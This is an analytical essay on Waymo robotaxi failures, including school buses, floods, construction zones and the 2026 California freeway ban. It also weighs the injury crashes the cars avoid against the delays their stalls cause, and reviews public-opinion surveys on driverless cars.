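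In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and passed a school bus before the bus had retracted its stop arm. By 14 November, Waymo had counted 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 of its cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The NTSB, however, linked at least one violation to wrong information from a remote worker.

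### Floods and road works

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Waymo didn't say why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash.

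The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if a faster road was likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 cars while it worked on a lasting fix. The April restrictions were evidently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

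Waymo's cars had a similar problem on freeways. The company began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into planned road works on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that the car sped up as it passed construction signs. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway.

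Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that, in the May cases, its software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone.

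Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, by which time every driverless car had the update.

### The November ban

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

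The next day, California Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic so crews could clear debris. A Waymo tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed behind them, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating area to keep them away from freeway closures. On 9 November, three more cars drove into coned-off road works, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

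On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

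The ban has no end date. The DMV will review it once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways and had no lasting fix.

By then, Waymo had filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes. The other followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the Waymo correctly stopped at the officer's signal, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November.

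### CNN's list of incidents

In June 2026 CNN published an analysis of hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly driven dangerously or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. The cars ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic and crime scenes, ignored emergency road closures, and came within inches of pedestrians. According to Scripps News, which carried CNN's summary, Waymo said it took public feedback seriously and was working on some of the issues, but that the incidents were largely isolated and the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful.

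Waymo is right about most rides. It provides over half a million trips a week, or about 26 million a year at that pace, so even 500 incidents in a year would be one per 52,000 trips. The list also doesn't show the true rate, because reporters never hear about many incidents.

The word "isolated" is harder to accept. Waymo's recalls describe 24 entries into closed freeway lanes and ramps in April, May, October and November, and 15 of them happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones.

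### Bolder settings or misread scenes

These failures have two plausible explanations. The tuning explanation is that Waymo traded one error for the other, so its bolder cars freeze less often but more often drive where they shouldn't. Uber made such a trade when it held back its test car's braking to avoid false alarms. The recognition explanation is that the cars misread unusual scenes whatever their settings, so the same car can freeze at one scene and drive into another. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who believes automated cars are safer than human drivers but says they often "can't understand context".

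Suppose a car avoids a lane when it estimates that the chance of the lane being closed is above a threshold. In this invented example, the cautious threshold is 1 in 2,000 and the bolder one is 1 in 1,000. The car meets three lanes, all closed.

| Car's estimate that the lane is closed | Cautious setting | Bolder setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Keeps out | Keeps out |
| 1 in 1,500 | Keeps out | Drives in |
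| 1 in 100,000 | Drives in | Drives in |

The bolder setting is to blame only for the 1 in 1,500 case. At 1 in 100,000, the car has misread the scene so badly that it enters on either setting. A misreading can also make the car too cautious. If it puts the chance at 1 in 100 for a lane that is actually open, it refuses to enter on either setting. Which error a misreading causes probably depends on what is in front of the car. A closed lane is often empty and looks like good road, while a junction with dead traffic lights is full of crossing cars.

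Waymo's own accounts allow a rough test.

| Failure | What the software had recognised | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus | Drove on because the software wrongly found it was in the way |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The water | Slowed but didn't stop |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Not the closure | Drove past the signs |
| Bay Area road works, May 2026 | Uncertain | Drove between the cones |
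| Officer's signal, May 2026 | The signal to stop | Moved off when traffic hid the officer |

The recognition explanation fits the Phoenix cases best and the flood case worst, since the car in the flood had detected the water and kept going. The flood case is also weak evidence for the tuning explanation, because the related recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, well before the reported change.

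The school bus failures required both a wrong prediction and a rule that made the car move. Waymo had changed the prediction but reports no change to the rule in that release. If most of the violations came after Waymo had corrected the rule, something else was probably wrong too.

The intrusions became prominent soon after the reported change, which seems to support the tuning explanation. However, Waymo also opened its freeway service in November 2025, and its robotaxis had far less opportunity to drive into freeway road works before then. Bolder cars should also freeze less, yet dozens of Waymos were stranded after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, between the intrusions of May and those of the autumn. The recognition explanation accounts for more of the record, although the weight the software gave to competing hazards clearly mattered in some cases.

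Nobody has published data that link the tuning to these incidents. Waymo could test the link by replaying the recorded scenes through its older, more cautious software, as Uber reran its crash data through new software. If the older version stays out of the closed lanes, the tuning was responsible. The logs would also show the probability the software assigned to each lane being closed.

A third test would compare needless stops and intrusions per mile for each software release, counting freeways and city streets separately. If the tuning explanation is right, stops should fall and intrusions should rise in the same release. If the recognition explanation is right, both should rise when the cars start driving somewhere new and fall when recognition improves.

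### A fallback for the whole fleet

A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects neither a fault nor the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), so it never starts its own fallback. Someone outside the car has to act. In these cases, Waymo or the DMV removed roads from the ODD for every car at once, which makes withdrawing from freeways a fleet-wide fallback.

A fleet-wide withdrawal works even when nobody knows why the cars are failing, provided it is broad enough. Waymo's limits of 6 November still let its cars reach some closed lanes, and three cars drove into road works on 9 November. The ban on all freeways removed that risk but also ended trips on the many freeways with no road works.

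Losing freeways affects riders mainly by making trips longer. Engadget notes that it could change the routes, length and cost of rides compared with Uber or Lyft. For example, a trip to the airport might be 14 miles by freeway at 55 mph, or 15 miles on city streets at 20 mph. The street route would take 45 minutes instead of about 15, and the car could serve fewer people because each trip would occupy it for three times as long. During the earlier pause, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* warned that longer rides could put off commuters.

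The ban affected riders in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, because the other eight had no freeway service. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, approved of the ban but told The New York Times that losing freeways was "a real problem for the airport business", WFTV reported. He said riders can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but the trip is less pleasant.

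## Do fewer crashes outweigh the blocked streets?

Waymo told Fortune that the incidents behind California's freeway ban had led to no collisions or injuries. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, reported the ban alongside the company's claim that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The ban and the claim can both be right, because a fleet can hurt fewer people than human drivers would and still obstruct traffic more often. Weighing safety against obstruction requires estimates of the injuries avoided and the delay caused, and the injuries avoided are much better documented.

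### Waymo's own count

Waymo publishes the largest comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the crashes on those miles, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Range that chance allows |
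|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last column applies the usual 95% confidence formula for rare events to Waymo's counts. It accounts for chance but not for errors in the human figures. The bottom row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo counts a crash in that row only if it can obtain a police report that records a serious injury or a death. If three such reports were missing, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

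Waymo bases its crash rates for human drivers on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Waymo's researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind this method, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

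When Waymo counts crashes, it leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police data wouldn't list such a car either. So if two drivers collide while merging around a stalled robotaxi, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi. The same rule applies to human drivers, but they probably cause fewer crashes of this kind.

In September 2026 Waymo said its 841 fewer injury crashes meant that "at least 841 people" were spared an injury. Assuming one injured person per crash is cautious, but the claim also assumes that every robotaxi mile replaced a mile a person would have driven. If only half did, human drivers would have had about 512 injury crashes on the replaced miles, compared with Waymo's roughly 183 on all its miles, so the robotaxis would have prevented about 330. If less than roughly 18% of robotaxi miles replaced human driving, the robotaxis would be adding injuries.

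### An outside check

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint paid for by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The study uses the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and covers July 2021 to December 2024.

For most of that time, companies had to report even a scrape, which few human drivers would do. The three researchers therefore read each report, judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police about the crash, and set aside 78% of the 736 crashes as too minor. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the rates were 0.28 and 1.49 per million miles, an 81% reduction (68%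 to 89%).

Whether a reasonable person would report a crash is a subjective judgement, so the researchers checked theirs against police involvement. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of those they had judged reportable. They also counted the doubtful crashes against the robotaxis.

The pooled human rate weights Los Angeles heavily, although Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city lowers the human injury rate from 1.49 to about 1.35 and the reduction from 81% to 79%, so the mix of cities explains little of the gap.

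The choice of streets within a city matters far more. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. Without its adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure is about 4.6. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo's covers mainly the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark matches those streets more closely but depends on more modelling than the IIHS benchmark, which probably makes human drivers in central San Francisco look safer than they are.

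Insurance claims are a third measure. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study counted liability claims, which people mostly make against whoever they think caused the crash, so it would miss many crashes in which someone rear-ended a cautious robotaxi.

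### Objections

Even Teoh and colleagues depend on Waymo for mileage data, and no other robotaxi company publishes enough data for a comparison. Two members of Teoh's group also wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA fined Cruise for leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, so companies can omit details but can be penalized for it. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on automated cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

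*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which used a language model to sort the same reports, provides evidence for that worry. The model rated 7.5% of injury crashes and 17.9% of airbag crashes as less severe than they were because the company's written account left out the injury or the airbag, though other fields in the report recorded it. The model also followed the companies' wording about who hit whom. It recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Human readers may be harder to sway, but they were reading the same accounts.

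Waymo has driven too few miles for a precise comparison of its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would be in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance is very weak evidence of a lower rate. Over 271 million miles, they would be in about six, and Waymo would need to have had at most one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives a more reliable estimate but doesn't show whether its cars are in fewer fatal crashes.

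The crash figures come from easier roads and weather. The human figures exclude freeways and the cities have little snow, so the comparison doesn't support claims about freeways or snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If all 64 cars had been as likely to be in an injury crash as the occupied ones, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from about 75% to about 66%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes. Jang compared the share of severe crashes that injured somebody and attributes about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars to empty vehicles.

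The crash record reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. That makes it a fair measure of the service, but it would stop being a good guide if a company gave each remote worker many more cars to look after. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Fortune that the software and vehicles also change constantly, so data from older miles may apply to a different product.

Comparing robotaxis with average human drivers sets a low bar, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that this is what the roads are like now, and Teoh and colleagues consider that comparison and one with a careful driver equally legitimate. Reimer wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" before they expand.

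None of these objections comes close to reversing the finding that there are fewer injury crashes. Estimates of the reduction vary widely, from about 1.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles (using the IIHS rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage) to about 3.1 (using Waymo's rates).

### The balance per million miles

The data on delays are much weaker than the data on crashes. San Francisco knew of 92 unplanned stops in eight months of 2022, or roughly 20 per million miles. The 124 obstruction tickets issued in 2024 come to about nine per million driverless miles in the city. Both counts are too low, so the unfavourable case below assumes ten times the 2022 figure.

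The delay per stop comes from the earlier example of a busy two-lane street, where a 20-minute blockage causes 25 vehicle-hours of delay and a 10-minute one about 6. This comparison assumes round values of $100,000 for an average injury crash and $20 for an hour of a person's time, rather than using the standard values that governments publish. Only the ratio between the two values, 5,000 hours to one injury crash, affects whether fewer crashes outweigh the delay.

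| Per million miles | Unfavourable to robotaxis | Favourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes avoided | 1.1 | 3.1 | Teoh and colleagues, reweighted; Waymo |
| Value at $100,000 each | $110,000 | $310,000 | Assumed price |
| Long stops | 200 | 20 | Ten times the 2022 count (assumed); the 2022 count |
| Vehicle-hours lost per stop | 25 | 6 | Invented street, 20 and 10 minutes |
| Person-hours lost, at 1.5 people per vehicle | 7,500 | 180 | Assumed occupancy |
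| Value at $20 an hour | $150,000 | $3,600 | Assumed price |
| **Balance** | **−$40,000** | **+$306,000** | |

The delay outweighs the injuries avoided only when every input is unfavorable to the robotaxis. With the lower injury figure and 20 stops of 20 minutes each, the injuries avoided are worth about seven times the delay. But delay grows with the square of a stop's length, so the result depends heavily on how long the stops last. The next table shows how many stops per million miles would cancel out the benefit of the injuries avoided.

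| Length of each stop | Stops that cancel 1.1 injury crashes | Stops that cancel 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 2,300 | about 6,600 |
| 10 minutes | about 590 | about 1,650 |
| 20 minutes | about 150 | about 410 |
| 40 minutes | about 37 | about 100 |

If each stop lasted 10 minutes, the cars would have to block busy streets about 30 times as often as the city recorded in 2022 to outweigh the benefit of fewer crashes. If each lasted 40 minutes, less than twice as often would be enough. The answer therefore depends on the number and length of the long stops, which Waymo keeps confidential. An average length wouldn't be enough to work it out, since one 40-minute stop does as much harm as sixteen 10-minute stops.

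The calculations leave out several things that favor robotaxis. Many stops happen on quiet streets and delay hardly anyone. The crashes that robotaxis avoid would also have damaged vehicles and blocked lanes. On the IIHS figures, Waymo has about 2.6 fewer reportable crashes per million miles. If each would have closed a lane of the same busy street for 40 minutes, avoiding them prevents about 260 vehicle-hours of delay, half the delay from 20 stalls of 20 minutes each.

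Everyday hesitation weighs against the benefit of fewer crashes. In the earlier example, a car that moved off a second late at 200 lights a day, with ten cars behind it, would cause about 5,600 vehicle-hours of delay per million miles. At the same prices, that delay would cost about $167,000, more than the lower value of the injuries avoided. The example is pessimistic because ten cars are rarely waiting behind, and the few robotaxis that researchers timed in Phoenix were no slower than people in the middle of a queue. It is also debatable whether a second lost by each of several million drivers is worth as much as the same total time lost in one long delay.

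### Why emergencies need a separate account

A blocked ambulance shouldn't be folded into these averages, because the harm is rare but can include a death. A fleet could have a good average for years and then cause serious harm in one night. The risks also aren't independent when many cars stall at once.

Suppose an ambulance has three possible routes, and on an ordinary day each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being blocked by a stalled car. All three are then blocked one time in a million. If a blackout raises the chance for each route to 30%, all three are blocked about 27 times in a thousand. One such hour in a year would carry about three-quarters of the year's total risk that an ambulance has no way through. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why preventing injuries on ordinary days doesn't make a blocked evacuation route less dangerous. A regulator could therefore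 accept the everyday balance between crashes and blocked streets and still demand separate limits, such as a cap on cars in one district or a tested plan for power cuts.

### Does caution buy the safety record?

If the low crash rate depended on the cars' readiness to freeze, cities would have to accept the stalls to keep it. The crash reports suggest that stopping and yielding do help. In same-direction sideswipes, Jang found that 65% of the automated cars were standing still at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the shares were 42% and 5%. Stopped cars also tend to have milder crashes. When the automated car had stopped, Teoh and colleagues judged 14% of the crashes serious enough to report, compared with about 43% when it was moving at 11 to 44 mph.

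In rear-end crashes, robotaxis are usually the car that gets hit. Among such crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang counted about 12 in which the automated car hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which it was hit (confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This method assumes that being hit depends only on how much a car is on the road, but a car that brakes abruptly might be hit more often, which would lower this ratio. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure rests on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. So the cars' braking has apparently not caused them to be hit more often than other cars, but the evidence that they are hit less often is thin.

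Waymo's larger data set shows the same pattern. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes were down only 48% and now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid entering a junction at the wrong moment more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

All of this concerns braking and giving way, which take seconds. It doesn't show that standing at a dark traffic signal for ten minutes makes a car any safer. The decision to stop involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses, but the length of the stop depends mostly on how fast remote staff answer, whether the car stopped where others can pass, and how soon somebody can move it by hand. A company can shorten stops by hiring more staff or sending crews sooner, without making the cars less cautious.

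It is harder to tell whether the cars could also stop less often without crashing more. Waymo reportedly made its cars drive more assertively during 2025. An early study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The figure is now 82% for all miles to date, over 100 million of which were driven in the first half of 2026. That is mildly reassuring, but Waymo has since changed how it builds the human benchmark, and a total for all years could hide a recent rise in the crash rate. It also wouldn't include cars that drove into closed lanes without hitting anyone.

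### Who gains and who waits

Even if fewer crashes outweigh the blocked streets, the result can be unfair, because Waymo earns the fares and its riders get the trips, while people on a bus behind a stalled car get neither. Waymo provided about 3.7 million trips in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to the state filings in Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*.

People outside the cars also benefit from fewer crashes. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, 179 would have involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, and many of the rest would have involved people in other cars. But nobody knows which crashes were avoided. A passenger stuck for 20 minutes knows who caused the delay, but can't tell whether a robotaxi has ever spared them an injury.

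Some people will also object to weighing crashes against delays at all. One view is that no number of five-minute delays adds up to a serious injury, so preventing crashes always matters more. Another is that a company has no right to delay people who never agreed to the service, even by five minutes and even if somebody else benefits. The first view overlooks how much a long delay can matter to somebody on the way to a hospital appointment. The second would rule out ordinary taxis and delivery vans, which also block streets, so it needs at least a limit on how much obstruction counts as normal.

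Compensation would answer part of the second objection. At the prices above, a 20-minute blockage of a busy two-lane street costs other people about $750. Charging the company that amount for 20 such stops per million miles would come to 1.5 cents a mile, which a robotaxi fare could easily cover. The money could go to the bus service, since a city can't find and repay each delayed driver. The charge would have to depend on the length of the stop and the traffic on the street. On the same formula, the company would owe less than $50 for a five-minute stop.

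## Will the public put up with cars that hesitate?

A charge for blocking streets would make companies pay for delays, but it wouldn't show whether the public will tolerate those delays. Riders can go back to ordinary taxis, but drivers, cyclists and bus passengers have no such choice when a robotaxi stops in front of them. Many residents rarely encounter a stalled car, but they vote, and officials listen to them. Pollsters have mostly asked people how they would feel as passengers, although a stalled car mainly delays people outside it.

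### Riding in one

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable. Another 3% answered "extremely" and 4% "very", and the survey's margin of error was 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

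Other surveys measure trust or willingness to try a ride. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a transport research centre's survey of 8,567 adults, conducted at about the same time as Pew's. YouGov polled 1,002 adults online in August 2025, and Kelley Blue Book reports a 2025 survey of 888 adults by AAA, the American motoring association. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* covers a study by Cox Automotive, which sells services to the car trade.

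| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | They would trust a self-driving car | 13% |
| YouGov | They would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount | 22% |
| Pew Research Center | They would be at least somewhat comfortable riding | 23% |
| Batur and Pendyala | They would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 25% |
| Cox Automotive | They are open to using robotaxis | 55% |

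Someone can be open to a ride and still expect to be nervous, which explains part of the gap between Cox and the other surveys. Cox's sample also looks unusual. In it, 18% of respondents had used a robotaxi, compared with 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in Batur and Pendyala's. Eighteen percent of American adults would be nearly 50 million people, while Waymo provides about 26 million trips a year, many of them presumably to regular customers.

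People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea. In Pew's survey, 40% of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, using a looser measure, found 72% of riders comfortable, compared with 21% of non-riders. Riding may itself improve people's opinion, as 83% of riders in the Cox survey said it had, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

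But people who are already comfortable with robotaxis are also the most likely to try a ride. If a quarter of adults felt comfortable before any robotaxi existed, and all riders came from that quarter, every rider would be comfortable even if riding changed nobody's mind. A fairer test would give free rides to randomly chosen people and survey them before and after. Riders' good opinions also don't show how they feel when someone else's robotaxi is blocking their bus.

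### Sharing the street

Batur and Pendyala's survey is one of the few that ask about being near self-driving cars. Only 22% of adults would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one, and 24.5% driving alongside one. Nearly the same share would feel comfortable riding in one, so people's unease isn't only about giving up control of the car. In 2023, an earlier study by the consumer research company J.D. Power found that 27% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were comfortable sharing the road with them.

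The people most exposed to dangerous driving may be a little more favourable towards automated cars. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed these cars more favourably than regular drivers did. About one in five adults told Batur and Pendyala's team that they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to say so as those who had not. These answers support the prediction that pedestrians will take advantage of cars that always yield, though they are only stated intentions.

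The closest most polls come to asking about delay is a question about congestion. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to have a negative effect on traffic congestion, 20% a positive effect, and 33% neither. More, 39%, expected a negative effect on road safety, so people seem to worry more about crashes than delays.

### Places with robotaxis and places without

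Public opinion of driverless cars is generally better where they operate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stalled cars were wearing out the public's patience. J.D. Power (2024) found that confidence in driverless cars was 76% among riders, 34% among people in robotaxi cities who had never ridden, and 20% among people elsewhere in the country who had never ridden. The 14-point gap between the two groups of non-riders is the more useful comparison, since neither group had chosen to ride. It is still imperfect, because companies launch in cities with many young people and technology workers.

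San Francisco has had more trouble with stalled robotaxis than anywhere else. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The poll appears to date from spring 2026, after the blackout and before the Fourth of July jam.

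Toronto had no driverless service when the polling firm Liaison Strategies surveyed residents in November 2026. Waymo had begun mapping the city the month before, ahead of a launch planned for 2028. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) summarises the result as support for testing only with a driver at the wheel. HeadTopics' *Poll* reports that 64% favoured such tests, while 36% favoured paid driverless rides and 51% opposed them. Asked what should happen next, 11% wanted a permanent paid service and 30% a limited trial. San Francisco's voters answered different questions, but the responses from the two cities differ greatly in tone.

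Polling in Texas is less encouraging for Waymo. The campaign group SAVE-US found that 36% of people in Austin considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*. Austin has had robotaxis the longest of the three, which fits the idea that familiarity helps, though even there most people didn't consider them safe. The group wants stricter rules, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Between 72% and 79% of respondents wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions, a penalty that California's notices to driverless cars don't carry.

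*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey, conducted between February and May 2026, of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates. Only 5% had recently used a driverless car, and most doubted the cars' safety. The county is much larger than Waymo's service area, so many respondents may never have had a driverless car stop in front of them.

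Exposure to robotaxis also explains little by itself about why attitudes differ between countries. Americans have far more experience of robotaxis than Poles, but in the table reproduced in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 31% of Americans would feel very or fairly comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 39% of Poles. The figure was 43% in Singapore and 20% in Britain, where London licensed its first robotaxis in August 2026. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* calls Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

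### What people do

Riders' behaviour is easier to interpret than their survey answers. Waymo announced 100,000 paid trips a week in August 2024 and now provides more than five times as many. Part of that growth comes from new cities and more cars, but people wouldn't keep paying if they found the cars' hesitation unbearable. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo fell while the share who would consider using it grew faster. People can think less of the company after reading about its stalled cars and still ride in them.

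Those trips don't show how the people behind the car react, for which complaints are the obvious measure. Fox 7 Austin reports "dozens of complaints" in that city about vehicles stalling, speeding and crashing, but doesn't say how many were about stalls or how many trips the vehicles made. A rough rate can be estimated for San Francisco, where SFMTA found six robotaxi incidents on the Saturday before the blackout. Waymo was then providing about 40,000 trips a day in California. If a third of them were in San Francisco, the city heard of about one problem for every 2,000 trips.

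It is hard to tell whether one in 2,000 is low, because nobody has published the equivalent for taxis and most people who sit behind a stalled car probably never report it. Complaint counts also rise when people learn whom to call. A city could get a better figure by sampling known stops and asking the bus passengers and drivers who were there what they thought.

### How much safer must the cars be?

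Psychologists have studied how people judge a machine's mistakes more thoroughly than how they judge its delays. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people to accept or reject different levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. They estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven cars. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk. A 2020 experiment by Peng Liu and other colleagues, which *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* summarises, likewise found that matching human safety was far from enough.

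In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people in total and attributed the public's high safety demands to two biases. People distrust algorithms, and most also think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem safer than they are. The researchers tried to correct these biases, with little success. The Cox survey, which asked a much cruder question, also found high demands, with 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanting it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver.

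By Waymo's count, human drivers have five to six times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, so on that measure the company already meets the lower of the two standards in the 2019 study. Few people seem to believe it. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adults, 61% picked a car driven by an average person and 11% picked a driverless one. The question was apparently about safety, since the next one asked which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* reports a survey in which 42% of Americans refused to ride even when assured that the cars were 100% safe.

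People trust a machine less after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to rely on an algorithm or a person for forecasts that would earn them money. Those who had first watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who hadn't watched the algorithm err gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Together, the two papers suggest that people start out fairly willing to trust a machine but withdraw that trust quickly. But these experiments concern numbers on a screen, and when a robotaxi stops for a bag, the person watching can see what it should have done.

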